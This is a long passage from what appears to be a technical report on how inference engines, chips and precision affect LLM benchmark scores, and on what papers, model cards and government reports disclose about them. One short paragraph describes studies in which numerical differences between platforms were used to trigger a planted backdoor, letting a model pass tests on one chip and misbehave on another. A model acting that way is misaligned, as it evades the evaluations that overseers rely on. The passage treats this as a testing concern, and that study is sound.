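| Kernels | Attention kernel and any tuned constants | Helpful for explaining a difference |
| Chips | Exact product, number and division of the model | Product and number for each configuration |
| Precision | Weights, activations and cache | The same, to separate quantization from numerical noise |
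| Prompts and sampling | Exact prompt tokens and the seed for each attempt | The same prompts and sampling settings in both configurations |
| Batching | The deterministic setting replaces it; otherwise, a record of every batch | Range of batch sizes |
| Results | Full text of the answers, or its hash | Score on each question in each configuration |

An outsider can't reproduce a closed API's results bit for bit because they can't fill in most of the middle column. They don't have the model files, can't choose the kernels and can't recreate the load from other customers, which Thinking Machines identify as the main reason an API's answers vary. A provider could run a deterministic mode, but outsiders could repeat the test only while the provider kept the same engine and chips in service.

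If the API serves an open-weight model, a reader can at least check for faults. *DiFR* (2025) compares a provider's output with that of a trusted copy of the model, allowing for some numerical noise. It measures how much noise is normal by running correct copies on two GPU types, with one or four GPUs, and with a second engine. It also tests whether the check catches deliberate faults, such as 4-bit weights in place of BF16 or a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0.

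### Why repeated runs are not enough

A tester who can't reproduce the output exactly can run the test several times and report the spread. The spread measures variation within one configuration, but it doesn't include systematic differences between configurations, because those are the same in every run.

Suppose that scores vary between configurations with a standard deviation of *c*, and between runs of one configuration with a standard deviation of *r*. The average of *n* runs on one configuration then has a standard deviation of

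√(*c*² + *r*²/*n*).

If both are 2 points, a single run has an uncertainty of 2.8 points. Averaging sixteen runs reduces it to 2.1, but more runs on that configuration cannot bring it below 2.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* reports an extreme case in which a 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B scored 17.7% over a set of benchmarks in vLLM, compared with 57.2% for the original. A spot check in the transformers library showed a much smaller drop, which pointed to a bug in vLLM. More runs in vLLM would have made the low score look more certain.

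The tester therefore has to run at least one contrasting configuration. It should be one that another competent tester might have chosen and should differ in whatever the reader is unsure about. For general use, a second engine on a different type of GPU works well because it changes the kernels, defaults and arithmetic together. If the scores differ, the tester can then change one setting at a time to find the cause.

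### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester runs 500 questions on engine A and again on engine B, with the same weights, prompts and greedy decoding.

| | Right on B | Wrong on B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on A | 334 | 18 |
| Wrong on A | 12 | 136 |

The model gets 352 questions right on A (70.4%) and 346 on B (69.2%), a difference of six questions, or 1.2 percentage points. Thirty questions change between right and wrong, of which the model answers 18 correctly only on A and 12 only on B.

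The standard error of this difference depends only on the questions that changed. If *b* questions favour A, *c* favour B and there are *N* in total, it is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*N*) / *N*.

The standard error of the difference here is √(30 − 36/500)/500, or about 1.1 points, which gives an approximate 95% interval from −0.9 to 3.3 points. If the two engines were equally good, each changed question would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 12 would occur about 36% of the time. The test found no clear advantage for either engine, but it doesn't rule out a systematic difference of three points.

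*When LLMs get significantly worse* gives a method for comparing the engines question by question, adapted from a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. A tester who treated the two scores as independent would get a standard error of 2.9 points and might dismiss a real difference as noise. A script for lm-eval does the calculation but checks only for a decline, so a tester who wants to detect a change in either direction needs the two-sided version.

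The two engines' scores could differ by at most 30/500, or 6 percentage points, which would happen if all 30 changes favoured the same engine. This limit is useful when a report gives the number of changed questions but not which engine each change favoured. It applies only to these two engines and these questions, since a third engine could change the results on other questions.

The uncertainty from the choice of questions is larger. A score of 70% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 points, if the questions stand for a wider set. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes two measures. *Generalized accuracy* is how well the model would do on all questions of this kind, and the 2 points matter most for this measure. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well it does on these particular questions. It has no error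 from the choice of questions, so the engine may be one of the largest remaining sources of uncertainty. A report should state which measure its error bars describe.

If the model answers each question several times with random sampling, the tester can average each question's scores on each engine and subtract one engine's average from the other's. With 500 questions, the standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation of the 500 differences divided by √500.

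### How many answers usually change

*When LLMs get significantly worse* also reports measurements to compare with the invented 6%. It tested Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks, with vLLM on eight H100s as the baseline.

| Change from the baseline | Questions that changed between right and wrong | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Same command again | 1.3% | 0.02 points |
| One GPU instead of eight | 2.4% | 0.01 points |
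| A100s instead of H100s | 2.7% | 0.14 points |
| Transformers instead of vLLM | 2.8% | 0.08 points |
| FP8 weights and activations | 8.7% | 0.04 points |
| FP8 cache and attention | 9.0% | −0.79 points |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | −1.73 points |

The two FP8 versions changed almost the same share of questions, but only one of them clearly made the model worse.

Load alone had a similar effect in *Detent*. Sending GSM8K questions to Qwen3-30B-A3B at three different loads changed the text of 790 of the 1,319 responses and the final answer in 33, but the score moved by at most 0.3 points, or four questions. For Llama 3.1 70B, 16 final answers changed, and the score again moved by at most 0.3 points.

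A tester with many configurations to compare can save time by leaving out questions whose results almost never change. *When LLMs get significantly worse* ran the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro ten times at a low temperature and found 5,604 that the model answered correctly every time or incorrectly every time. The remaining questions accounted for 2,116 of the 2,472 changes caused by 4-bit weights. A limit on the error calculated from the shorter test would be too low, because it would miss the other 356 changes.

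It may be possible to estimate numerical noise from a single run. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found that noise shifts a token's probability most when that probability is between 0.1 and 0.9, by similar amounts across four models and several types of GPU. They suggest that a tester could use the token probabilities from one run to estimate how susceptible it was to noise. This would be useful for an API that returns probabilities, but it is only a suggestion so far, and it would not detect a wrong default setting or a bug.

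### Close to a threshold, or one point apart

An engine effect of 1.2 points changes the outcome of only some decisions. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 70% or more on the invented test. The model scores 70.4% on engine A and 69.2% on engine B, so it reaches the threshold only on engine A. Neither score is wrong, so the company needs to name a configuration in advance or specify what happens when configurations disagree. If the aim is to avoid missing a dangerous model, the company can act when any reasonable configuration reaches the threshold.

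If the model had scored 78% on engine A, knowing that there were 30 changes would be enough to settle the question, because its score on engine B would be at least 72% even if all 30 counted against it.

Suppose a second model gets 347 questions right on engine A, one point behind the first model's 352. On engine B, the first model drops to 346. If the second stays at 347, the order reverses, but if it also loses six questions, the first model's lead is unchanged. The size of an engine effect often depends on the model, so the tester has to run both models on both engines to find out.

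Running both models on the same engine still doesn't show that the first is better in general. Two different models usually disagree on far more questions than one model's runs on two engines do. If these two disagree on 105 questions, split 55 to 50, the standard error of the difference is 2 points, twice the lead, so the tester should report that the models are tied on this test. At that rate of disagreement, reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 8,400 questions.

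### Should evaluations have to be deterministic?

Supporters of deterministic inference argue that it helps with debugging and auditing. If an engine always gives the same answer to the same request, a developer who installs an update and sees a change knows that the update caused it. Cooper and colleagues add that audits in finance, healthcare and law require replaying a model's exact response. With a batch-invariant engine, an outsider who has the same model and machine can rerun one disputed request and compare the text, without recreating the requests that were batched with it. At least one leading developer has taken on the engineering work involved. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* describes DeepSeek-V4's training software as batch-invariant and deterministic from end to end.

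Gond and colleagues object that batch-invariant matrix multiplication was up to 63% slower than NVIDIA's standard library in their tests, and that developers have to maintain a second set of kernels. They propose generating tokens at full speed, rechecking them in fixed-size groups and redoing any that don't match, which slows only the requests that need determinism. They list evaluation and auditing among the tasks that need it, so they object to slowing ordinary traffic, not to deterministic evaluation. Their method helps testers less, because testers need every answer checked. When all requests were deterministic, *Detent* measured the median response time of their method at four to five times that of Detent's own.

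*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) objects to deterministic inference on principle. It argues that a language model defines a probability distribution over answers, and that reducing this to one fixed answer hides uncertainty, alternative lines of reasoning and safety failures. It recommends that testers try to reproduce the distribution instead. This is a good argument against judging a model by a single greedy answer, but deterministic kernels don't require greedy decoding. A tester can use a hundred seeds, get a hundred different answers and still reproduce each one.

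A deterministic mode selects one order of addition from many equally valid ones, and its score partly reflects the chance effects of that order. On GSM8K, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 93.63% with SGLang's deterministic mode and 94.16% with Detent's kernels. The gap of seven questions is small enough to be chance, but each method would reproduce its own score indefinitely, so a reader who sees ten identical runs could easily mistake repeatability for accuracy.

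Requiring determinism for every published score would therefore provide the wrong kind of assurance for many purposes. On the GSM8K workload, determinism increased the time per token by 40% to 90%. With about the same amount of compute, the tester could have run the evaluation on a second engine and learned whether the score depends on the engine.

### Choosing between them

The method should depend on the claim the reader wants to check. A reader checking particular outputs, such as a disputed transcript or a suspected bug, should use bitwise reproduction if they have the model files and the same chips. For claims about how well a model performs, the tester should run a contrasting configuration and publish the score on every question, even if the original run was deterministic.

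For a threshold or a ranking, the reader should then compare the margin with the largest shift the changed questions could have caused. If the margin is larger, the conclusion holds for the configurations tested. If it is smaller, the tester should add configurations or questions, or report that the result is inconclusive.

With a closed API, the tester can repeat the test on several days and, if another cloud company offers the same model, run it there too to compare. If the test runs on only one service, the error range covers only that service's variation over those days, and the report should say so.

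## What research papers, model cards and system cards disclose

In nearly a fifth of recent conference papers that used an open-weight model, the researchers neither named an inference engine nor linked to usable code. That share comes from counts by Pape and colleagues, who surveyed more than 35,000 papers. They didn't check whether the papers included the chips, precision or batch size, so their survey doesn't show how many contain a full disclosure.

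### A survey of 9,018 papers

Pape and colleagues collected papers accepted from 2023 to 2025 at leading conferences in machine learning (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and language processing (ACL and EMNLP). They narrowed the collection with a keyword search, then used a language model to pick out 9,018 papers in which researchers had generated text with an open-weight model. This last step excluded papers that tested only closed models and papers on images or audio.

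The same language model searched each paper for the name of an engine and a link to the paper's code. If the link led to GitHub, a script checked whether the repository contained a file describing the software environment, such as a list of required packages. The table regroups the counts so that each paper appears once.

| What the authors provided | Papers | Share of 9,018 |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub with an environment file | 3,860 | 42.8% |
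| Code on GitHub without an environment file | 1,778 | 19.7% |
| A link to another site, which the script did not inspect | 663 | 7.4% |
| No usable code, but the name of an engine in the text | 1,000 | 11.1% |
| No usable code and no engine named | 1,717 | 19.0% |

The last two rows combine papers that had no link to code with papers whose linked GitHub repository had disappeared, was empty or held only documentation. In the first group, 820 of 2,257 papers (36%) named an engine, compared with 180 of 460 (39%) in the second. The transformers library was by far the most common engine in both groups. About 63% of all 6,098 GitHub repositories had an environment file.

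Pape and colleagues report how often papers name an inference engine only for papers without usable code. They don't give this figure for the 5,638 papers with source code on GitHub, which make up more than 60% of the total. Their counts therefore support their conclusion, that researchers rarely report the specific inference stack, only for papers without usable code. Researchers who publish their code may be more careful about such details, or they may leave them out because they expect readers to look in the repository.

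The survey's criteria were also fairly loose. The language model was instructed to accept a phrase like "the standard HuggingFace implementation" as naming transformers, even without a version. It also counted managed APIs such as Together AI and routers such as OpenRouter as engines, so a paper that said only "we used OpenRouter" passed. Some of these researchers could not have given much more detail, because the 9,018 papers include tests of open-weight models through an API.

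The check for environment files was generous too. It accepted `requirements.txt` and Dockerfiles, which usually name the engine if the project needs one, but it also accepted Makefiles and JavaScript's `package.json`, which may have nothing to do with how the model ran. Pape and colleagues acknowledge that even a proper dependency file may not pin its versions. A repository with none of these files may still reveal the engine, for example in a line of code that imports vLLM. A reader of those 1,778 papers may be able to find the engine's name but will struggle to find its version.

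Pape and colleagues checked 50 papers by hand at each stage. Their judgments matched the language model's classifications 88% of the time on which papers to include, 96% on code and 94% on engines. With only 50 papers, the true rate of agreement on engines could be anywhere from about 84% to 98%. In most of the disagreements about engines, the model had misclassified a low-level kernel library as an engine, so the true share of papers that name an engine may be slightly below 36%.

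Even a paper in the top row of the table can leave out most of the serving configuration. A dependency file might list vLLM 0.10.2, but it has no place for the number format, the chips or the number of concurrent requests. Those details may be in a launch script, or they may not be recorded. A better disclosure can fit in one sentence. Pape and colleagues, for example, state that they ran an AWQ-quantized version of Qwen3-235B on vLLM 0.13.0 with greedy decoding.

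### Two smaller audits

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, read far fewer papers but checked each one for more details. They began the study after finding two reports whose scores for the same model on SWE-bench Verified differed by about ten points. The testers had used different agent scaffolds, and neither report gave enough detail to show whether the scores were comparable.

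An audit covered the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks. Eight test agents, for example on software faults or web browsing, and the other four are older tests such as GSM8K and MMLU. Each paper received a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five categories. One category, inference settings, covered the model, engine, sampling settings, random seed and date of the test. The average score in this category was 0.56 for the agent benchmarks and 0.50 for the others. Most papers gave the temperature or mentioned greedy decoding but usually left out the engine, seed and date.

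A paper can get a full mark in this category without naming an engine. AgentBench named none for the open-weight models it tested, but Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave it a full mark, citing its clear statement of the sampling method and the number of attempts per task. SWE-bench also stated both but got half a mark because it named no engine for its open-weight model. Since the two papers got different marks despite the same omission, the averages are weak evidence of how often benchmark authors disclose the engine.

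The sample has other limits. One auditor scored each paper once. Moghadasi and Ghaderi planned to include fifteen papers but ended with twelve, partly because they could not open some of the sources. They scored two of the twelve, OSWorld and MLE-bench, from the abstract and the repository's introductory page. They chose papers that introduced benchmarks, while most published scores come from later papers that use those benchmarks.

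Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit found that none of the eight agent papers identified its software environment by a container digest, although several gave an image label. The audit found no false statements about how a test was run, and every score of zero was due to an omission. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that evaluation software should record the missing details automatically. Their template for such a record has an entry for the engine but none for chips, precision or batching.

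Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026), in *ReproEvalCard*, audited 55 papers from 2022 to 2025 on multi-stage systems, such as a model that searches documents before it answers. They found no controls on randomness, such as a fixed seed, in 75% of the papers, and no record of the intermediate steps in 61%. The results cover only multi-stage systems, and with 55 papers, even a random sample would have a margin of error of more than ten percentage points in either direction.

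Without the seed, a reader can't repeat random sampling exactly, even with a good description of the engine and chips and access to identical hardware. If the reader gets a different final answer, they also need the intermediate steps to find where the two runs diverged. In a multi-stage system, the cause could be a different search result, unrelated to the serving configuration.

### Hardware that did not run the test

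A chip named in a paper or model card may not be the one that produced the scores. According to Moghadasi and Ghaderi, the SWE-bench paper reports that training its own model, SWE-Llama, took 20 hours on four NVIDIA A100s, but it gives no corresponding figure for running the benchmark. Someone searching the paper for hardware could easily list the A100s as the evaluation hardware in a comparison.

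The auditors applied this distinction inconsistently. Under cost, they gave the SWE-bench paper no credit for reporting training time, but they gave the paper that introduced MBPP full credit, citing its disclosure of the compute and carbon emissions from training.

Frontier developers often describe training in a separate chapter, such as "Model Data and Training" in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Any chips named in such a chapter are those used for training. Developers may train on one type of chip and serve the finished model on several others, so readers can't reliably infer the evaluation hardware from the training chapter.

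NVIDIA's cards for the models it hosts have a "Test Hardware" field. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) lists the B200 GPU in that field, and vLLM and SGLang under "Acceleration Engine". *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* (2026), the card for a smaller model, lists the H100 and vLLM. Both cards also contain a table of benchmark scores, so a reader could reasonably assume that the scores came from those chips and engines.

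DeepSeek, the Chinese company that developed the two models, seems to have run the tests itself. The notes below the Pro model's scores name DeepSeek's own agent software, two of the ten benchmarks are internal test sets, and NVIDIA states that it did not develop the model. NVIDIA's "Test Hardware" field most likely lists the chips on which NVIDIA checked that the model ran properly, rather than the chips used to produce the scores.

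Nine of the Flash model's scores are identical to the first decimal place on both model cards, though one card lists H100s and the other B200s. DeepSeek sampled at a temperature of 1.0, so a second run on different chips would be very unlikely to produce nine identical scores. NVIDIA evidently printed the same results twice, and at least one of the hardware entries doesn't describe the runs that produced them. The score tables also include closed models from Anthropic, which DeepSeek could not have loaded into vLLM on its own GPUs.

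The next table shows what remains if a reader separates the two kinds of information on the Pro card.

| Setting | What the DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 card states | Does it describe the scored runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Engine | vLLM and SGLang | Probably not |
| Chips | B200, with no number of chips | Probably not |
| Precision | Not stated | – |
| Batching | Not stated | – |
| Number of repeats | Not stated | – |
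| Speculative decoding | The model includes a module for it | Use during the tests not stated |
| Agent software | Minimal mode of DeepSeek Harness | Yes, for the public coding benchmarks |
| Reasoning effort and sampling | Maximum effort, temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 | Yes, for the public coding benchmarks |
| Match with the released model | Same model version; serving configuration not compared | Only the version |

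Readers therefore learn the agent setup and sampling settings, but almost nothing about the serving configuration. The card's format could easily include more. NVIDIA writes "Undisclosed" in several fields about training and test data, so readers know that information is missing. The card has no field for precision, so readers can much more easily overlook that it is missing.

Even if the hardware entries described the scored runs, they would need more detail, because a reader can't infer the number of chips without knowing the precision. The Flash model's 304 billion parameters take up 152 GB at four bits each. An H100 has 80 GB, so "H100" must mean at least two. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights alone would need eight. The Pro model's 1.65 trillion parameters take up 825 GB at four bits each.

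The missing details matter when scores are close. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests models on command-line tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 87.9, Anthropic's Fable 5 88.0 and Kimi K3 88.3. Sampling noise at a temperature of 1.0 could change their order. The card gives neither the number of attempts nor an error range, so readers can't tell from these scores which model is best.

Discrepancies between cards are hard to interpret without such details. On CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, the Flash card lists a score of 83.1 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, while the Pro card lists 78.3 for Opus 4.8 and 83.1 for Fable 5. Somebody probably copied Fable 5's score into the wrong column, since the two 83.1 figures match exactly, though a new test or a change of configuration could in principle explain the 4.8-point difference. A date and a short description of the set-up beside each score would let a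 reader quickly tell which explanation is right.

### Frontier developers' own reports

Reports on closed models pose a different problem, since the developer usually runs the tests on its own systems and readers can't repeat them. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the chemical and biological tests in three such reports with STREAM, a reporting standard they had helped to write. The reports, all from spring 2025, covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

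At least one of the three reports satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria in full or in part, and at least one fully satisfied 8 of them. Descriptions of individual tests satisfied fewer. OpenAI's description of a laboratory protocol test satisfied 11 of the 20 applicable criteria at least in part, and its description of a set of long-form questions satisfied 8 of 22. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report and 5 of 19 in Google DeepMind's.

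The developers often omitted different details. All three reported scores on a version of the same virology test. Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but no scores from human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave experts' scores but no labelled confidence intervals. Each could have improved its report by including the kind of information a competitor had already published.

The virology test also shows that the answer format can hide a difference between models. OpenAI used a version with one correct option per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. The test's developers later ran both models on a harder version, in which a model has to identify every correct option. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The answer format is not part of the serving configuration, but it has to be reported with it, because a reader who saw only the scores might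 attribute the change to the inference engine.

Reed and colleagues did not examine whether the three developers' reports named engines, chips or precision, and no STREAM criterion in their summary mentions these details. They found that none of the reports fully described *elicitation*, meaning the prompts, tools, sampling and computing time that testers use to get the best performance from a model. Differences in elicitation can change a score far more than numerical noise does.

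The comparison was careful but small. For most tests, two people scored the report separately and then settled their differences with the third author, but only one person made the first assessment of the Gemini report. Reed and colleagues also invited the companies' safety teams to object before they finished. They chose some of the most detailed reports at the time, so other developers' reports from that spring were probably less detailed. They had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over the years.

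### Does the tested model match the released one?

The 2026 reports describe some differences between the tested and released systems, mainly in safeguards. OpenAI first ran GPT-6 Astra without its production safeguards on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which test whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 78.5% and 30.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers using Astra with its safeguards on would presumably see less of this ability.

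Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two configurations. Fable has extra safeguards that prevent it from carrying out certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A report of a score in such a field has to state which configuration Anthropic tested, because a refusal could count as a wrong answer. NVIDIA's card for DeepSeek-V4-Pro similarly labels a column "Fable-5 (w/ fallback)", which suggests that another model answered some of the requests.

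A developer can correctly report that the tested and released systems match in one respect without saying whether they match in others. The two systems may have the same weights but different safeguards, or the same safeguards but different number formats. If a developer tests a BF16 copy and then serves an FP8 one, the statement "we tested the released model" is true of the original weights but not of the version that customers use.

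When testing the worst a model could do, it makes sense for a developer to turn the safeguards off and use the configuration that gives the highest score. A test of whether the safeguards work should use the configuration that customers will get, because a good result on a research set-up may not carry over to it. Pape and colleagues found that changing only the engine moved one model's rate of harmful answers by 8.9 points.

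They also cite two 2026 studies in which attackers exploited numerical differences between platforms to activate a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted in a model. A model with such a backdoor could pass every test on one type of chip and misbehave on another. Backdoors are unlikely to explain an ordinary gap between scores, but a safety test on hardware the developer doesn't use in production could miss one, however many questions it included.

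### Why developers might keep the configuration private

Developers have some good reasons not to publish their whole serving configuration. The first is commercial, since a rival who knows the chips, precision and batch size can estimate what a model costs to run, and perhaps how large it is. For example, if one copy of a model runs on eight 80 GB GPUs with its weights in FP8, it can have at most 640 billion parameters. Publishing those details would reveal that upper limit even if the developer keeps the model's size secret.

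A developer may serve one model on several kinds of chip and update the inference engine many times during the model's life, so a precise description of the infrastructure could be out of date by the time anyone reads it. Customers might also wrongly take the description as a promise.

A third reason is that readers without the weights can't rerun the test, so an exact list of settings is of little use to them.

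Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may omit details of elicitation because these could help attackers or have commercial value. This is their guess about motives, and it concerns prompts and tools more than engines and chips. The same reasons could apply to a serving configuration, though the name of a GPU would help an attacker less than a prompt that draws out dangerous answers.

These reasons are much weaker for open-weight models. Anyone can see how large the model is, and many readers have the weights and could rerun the test if they knew the configuration. The developer may still want to keep details of its data centre private, but it can repeat the evaluation on a public engine and rented chips and describe that configuration in full.

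### Disclosure without naming the hardware

For a closed model, the objections count against publishing a full list of settings. They don't count against telling readers how much the score depends on those settings. Pape and colleagues recommend that leaderboards, where feasible, test each model on both a reference engine and a fast production engine and report the difference in score. A developer could do the same internally and publish the result without identifying either engine. Such a statement might read:

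> *This example is invented.* We ran all 500 questions on two configurations that serve customers. They use different chips and engine builds but the same weights and number format. The model scored 71.2% on the first and 70.6% on the second, and it answered 23 questions correctly on only one of the two. We completed both runs between 2 and 5 March 2026, with production safeguards on.

A rival learns from this that the developer uses at least two kinds of chip, which it could probably have guessed, but other readers learn much more. Of the 23 questions whose result changed between configurations, 13 favoured the first and 10 the second, so the model got three more right on the first. That difference of 0.6 points has a standard error of about 1 point, so it isn't clear evidence that either configuration is better. If the developer had promised extra precautions at a score of 70%, the model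 would have reached that score on both configurations.

The statement also addresses the other objections. Readers can tell from its dates that it covers a particular week and guarantees nothing about later ones. Readers without the weights can use it immediately, whereas if they had only the names of two GPUs, they would have to guess how much the choice mattered. For these readers, a measured range is often more useful than a complete list of settings.

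When the infrastructure changes, the developer can rerun the same questions and add the new score to the report. Developers can already record such updates in system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a dated change log, which OpenAI used six days after publication to note that it had clarified how its alignment tests worked. An entry for a new engine or number format would need only the date, the new score and the number of questions whose results changed.

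Instead of running a test twice, a developer could state how closely the tested system matched production. The statement is useful only if it specifies which of the weights, number format, engine build and safeguards matched. Production may include several configurations, so the developer should also state whether the tested one handled most of the traffic or only a small part. If the tested system matched production, customers know that the score applies to the service they use, but not how much it would change on a different configuration.

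Running every agent test twice would be expensive, since Moghadasi and Ghaderi estimate that a full run of a large agent benchmark costs thousands of dollars per model. A developer can reduce the cost by running the second configuration on a random sample of the tasks. If about 12 results (6%) change in a sample of 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference in scores will be about 1.7 points. That is too large to detect ordinary numerical noise but small enough to reveal a serious fault, such as an unintended repetition penalty.

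The main weakness of a sensitivity range is that the developer chooses the configurations. A developer could compare two copies of the same engine on the same type of chip, which would almost always agree, and present the agreement as evidence of stability. The statement therefore has to name the kinds of setting that differed, as the invented example does, even if it doesn't give their values. A range from two engines with the same number format gives no information about a quantized version.

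Readers also have to trust that the developer ran what it described. When details of elicitation are confidential, Reed and colleagues propose that the developer share them in full with an independent third party, who checks them and publicly confirms that the evaluation followed good practice. This would work equally well for serving configurations. The third party could compare the launch scripts and logs with the published statement and confirm that the two configurations differed. It could also check whether the developer had run other configurations and left out their scores, which readers can't detect from a published range.

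## What government testing reports disclose

Government institutes test AI models to find out whether they could help with cyberattacks or weapons, and how far one country's developers are behind another's. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, does this testing. NIST has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers an open-weight model from a Chinese company, has one of the center's more detailed descriptions of a serving configuration. It gives the chips, the number format and the reason for choosing that format, but not the inference engine.

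### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers rather than through an API from Z.ai or another company. It warns that tests through those APIs might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. CAISI (2026) had published a shorter evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. The table covers the same questions for both evaluations.

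| Question | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GLM-5.2, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Engine and version | Not stated | Not stated |
| Precision | Not stated | FP8 version of the model; cache format not stated |
| Batching | Not stated | Not stated |
| Chips | H200 and B200 | H200, B200 and B300 |
| Number of chips, and which ran each benchmark | Not stated | Not stated |
| Sampling and context settings | "Developer-recommended", without values | "Developer-recommended", without values |
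| Reproduction check | GPQA Diamond | GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026 |

CAISI chose FP8 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users, based on a listing on OpenRouter. The choice makes sense for a report on the product that customers get. But an attacker with enough GPUs could run the unquantized weights, so a test of the worst the model can do should arguably use those. Eight-bit formats usually reduce accuracy only slightly, so the difference was probably small.

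The most serious omission is the inference engine. CAISI had H200s, so it is unlikely to have used Ollama, whose defaults caused the largest gaps that Pape and colleagues measured. But Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so any engine's support for the model was only weeks old when CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July. If the report gave the engine's name and version, readers could check whether a later bug fix affects the scores.

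CAISI does not state the precision at which it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, so very different set-ups are possible. If the model had the same 1.65 trillion parameters as the August version described on NVIDIA's model card, its weights would take up 1,650 GB at eight bits each. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB of memory in total. On those chips, CAISI would have had to either store much of the model in fewer than eight bits per weight or split each copy across more than eight GPUs.

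The chip assignment probably matters less, even though the H200 belongs to an older generation than the B200 and B300, because changing the GPU type usually has little effect on scores on a large benchmark.

The July report also compares GLM-5.2 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On all eight benchmarks that appear in both reports, the DeepSeek scores match those from May after rounding, so CAISI evidently reused the earlier results. It may have updated its inference engine between the two evaluations. GLM-5.2 leads 91.4% to 90.4% on GPQA Diamond, a difference of two questions out of 198, which a change in the server could account for.

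CAISI's error bars don't include that uncertainty and seem to cover only the choice of questions. CAISI gives GLM-5.2's GPQA score a standard error of 2.0 points, which matches the usual formula for a sample of 198 questions (√(0.914 × 0.086/198)).

### What the reproduction checks can catch

CAISI reran the developers' benchmarks "to rule out the presence of inference or configuration errors". For GLM-5.2, it also wanted to confirm that quantization had not made the model much worse. A score that matches the developer's is good evidence against serious faults, because a server that garbled the chat template or cut off long answers would probably lower the GPQA Diamond score by many points.

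Smaller faults could go undetected. CAISI doesn't give the developers' scores or say how closely its own had to match them, and its results omit its AIME 2026 score. If two correctly configured runs of GPQA Diamond would differ on about 12 of the 198 questions, the standard error of the difference in scores is √12/198, or 1.7 percentage points, so a reader could easily mistake a real loss of three points for noise.

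Some faults barely affect GPQA scores, such as Ollama's repetition penalty, which hurt GSM8K scores far more. Adding AIME 2026 was an improvement because some faults show up in long calculations but not in short answers. A BF16 recurrent state, for example, badly hurt one model's AIME score but hardly changed its MMLU score.

The weakness of a mathematics test is that the best models now solve nearly all of it. CAISI's own statistical model shows how much this matters. It gives the probability that a model solves a task as

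*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)),

where *θ* is the model's ability and *δ* is the task's difficulty. Suppose a serving fault lowers *θ* by 0.405, which cuts the odds of solving any task by a third. The table applies this loss to three of GLM-5.2's scores, with the simplifying assumption that all tasks in a benchmark are equally hard. OTIS-AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, stands in for AIME 2026.

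| Benchmark | CAISI's score | Score with the fault | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6% | 97.9% | 0.7 points, less than one problem |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4% | 87.6% | 3.8 points, seven or eight questions |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (285 hacking challenges) | 39.3% | 30.1% | 9.2 points, about 26 challenges |

This fault would not show up at all on the mathematics test and would be borderline detectable on GPQA. Governments run these evaluations for results like the hacking test score, which the fault would lower by almost a quarter.

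A match between CAISI's scores and Z.ai's published scores can't reveal an error that both share. CAISI followed Z.ai's recommended settings, and both may have used an engine with the same bug. The match is also a weaker check on quantization because CAISI doesn't state which version Z.ai tested. If Z.ai's published scores also came from the FP8 version, the match shows that two FP8 servers agree, but not how much FP8 reduces accuracy.

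A check can fail because of the prompt rather than the server. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics benchmarks, and without it the scores were 5% to 10% lower. A tester who didn't know about the prompt could have wasted time looking for a bug in the engine.

The largest gap in the checks is in agent evaluations. A GPQA question ends after one answer, while CAISI gave agents a budget of one million weighted tokens for the hacking challenges, counting input tokens at a reduced rate. A fault in the cache, the context limit or the code that extracts tool calls from the model's text might appear only in runs this long.

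This matters for CAISI's main finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own figures showed the model level with rivals about two months old. The model did worse than those figures suggest on three benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported. Two of them, the hacking challenges and a programming test called PortBench, are long agent tasks, so a check on GPQA can't rule out a serving fault there. Such a fault is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the model scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, another agent test, compared with 79% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

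SWE-bench Verified is a poor choice for a reproduction check on agents, even though many developers publish a score on it. CAISI's scores on it tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets, so a low score would not be evidence of a problem with the server.

### How GLM-5.3 went from 0.61 to 8.34 points

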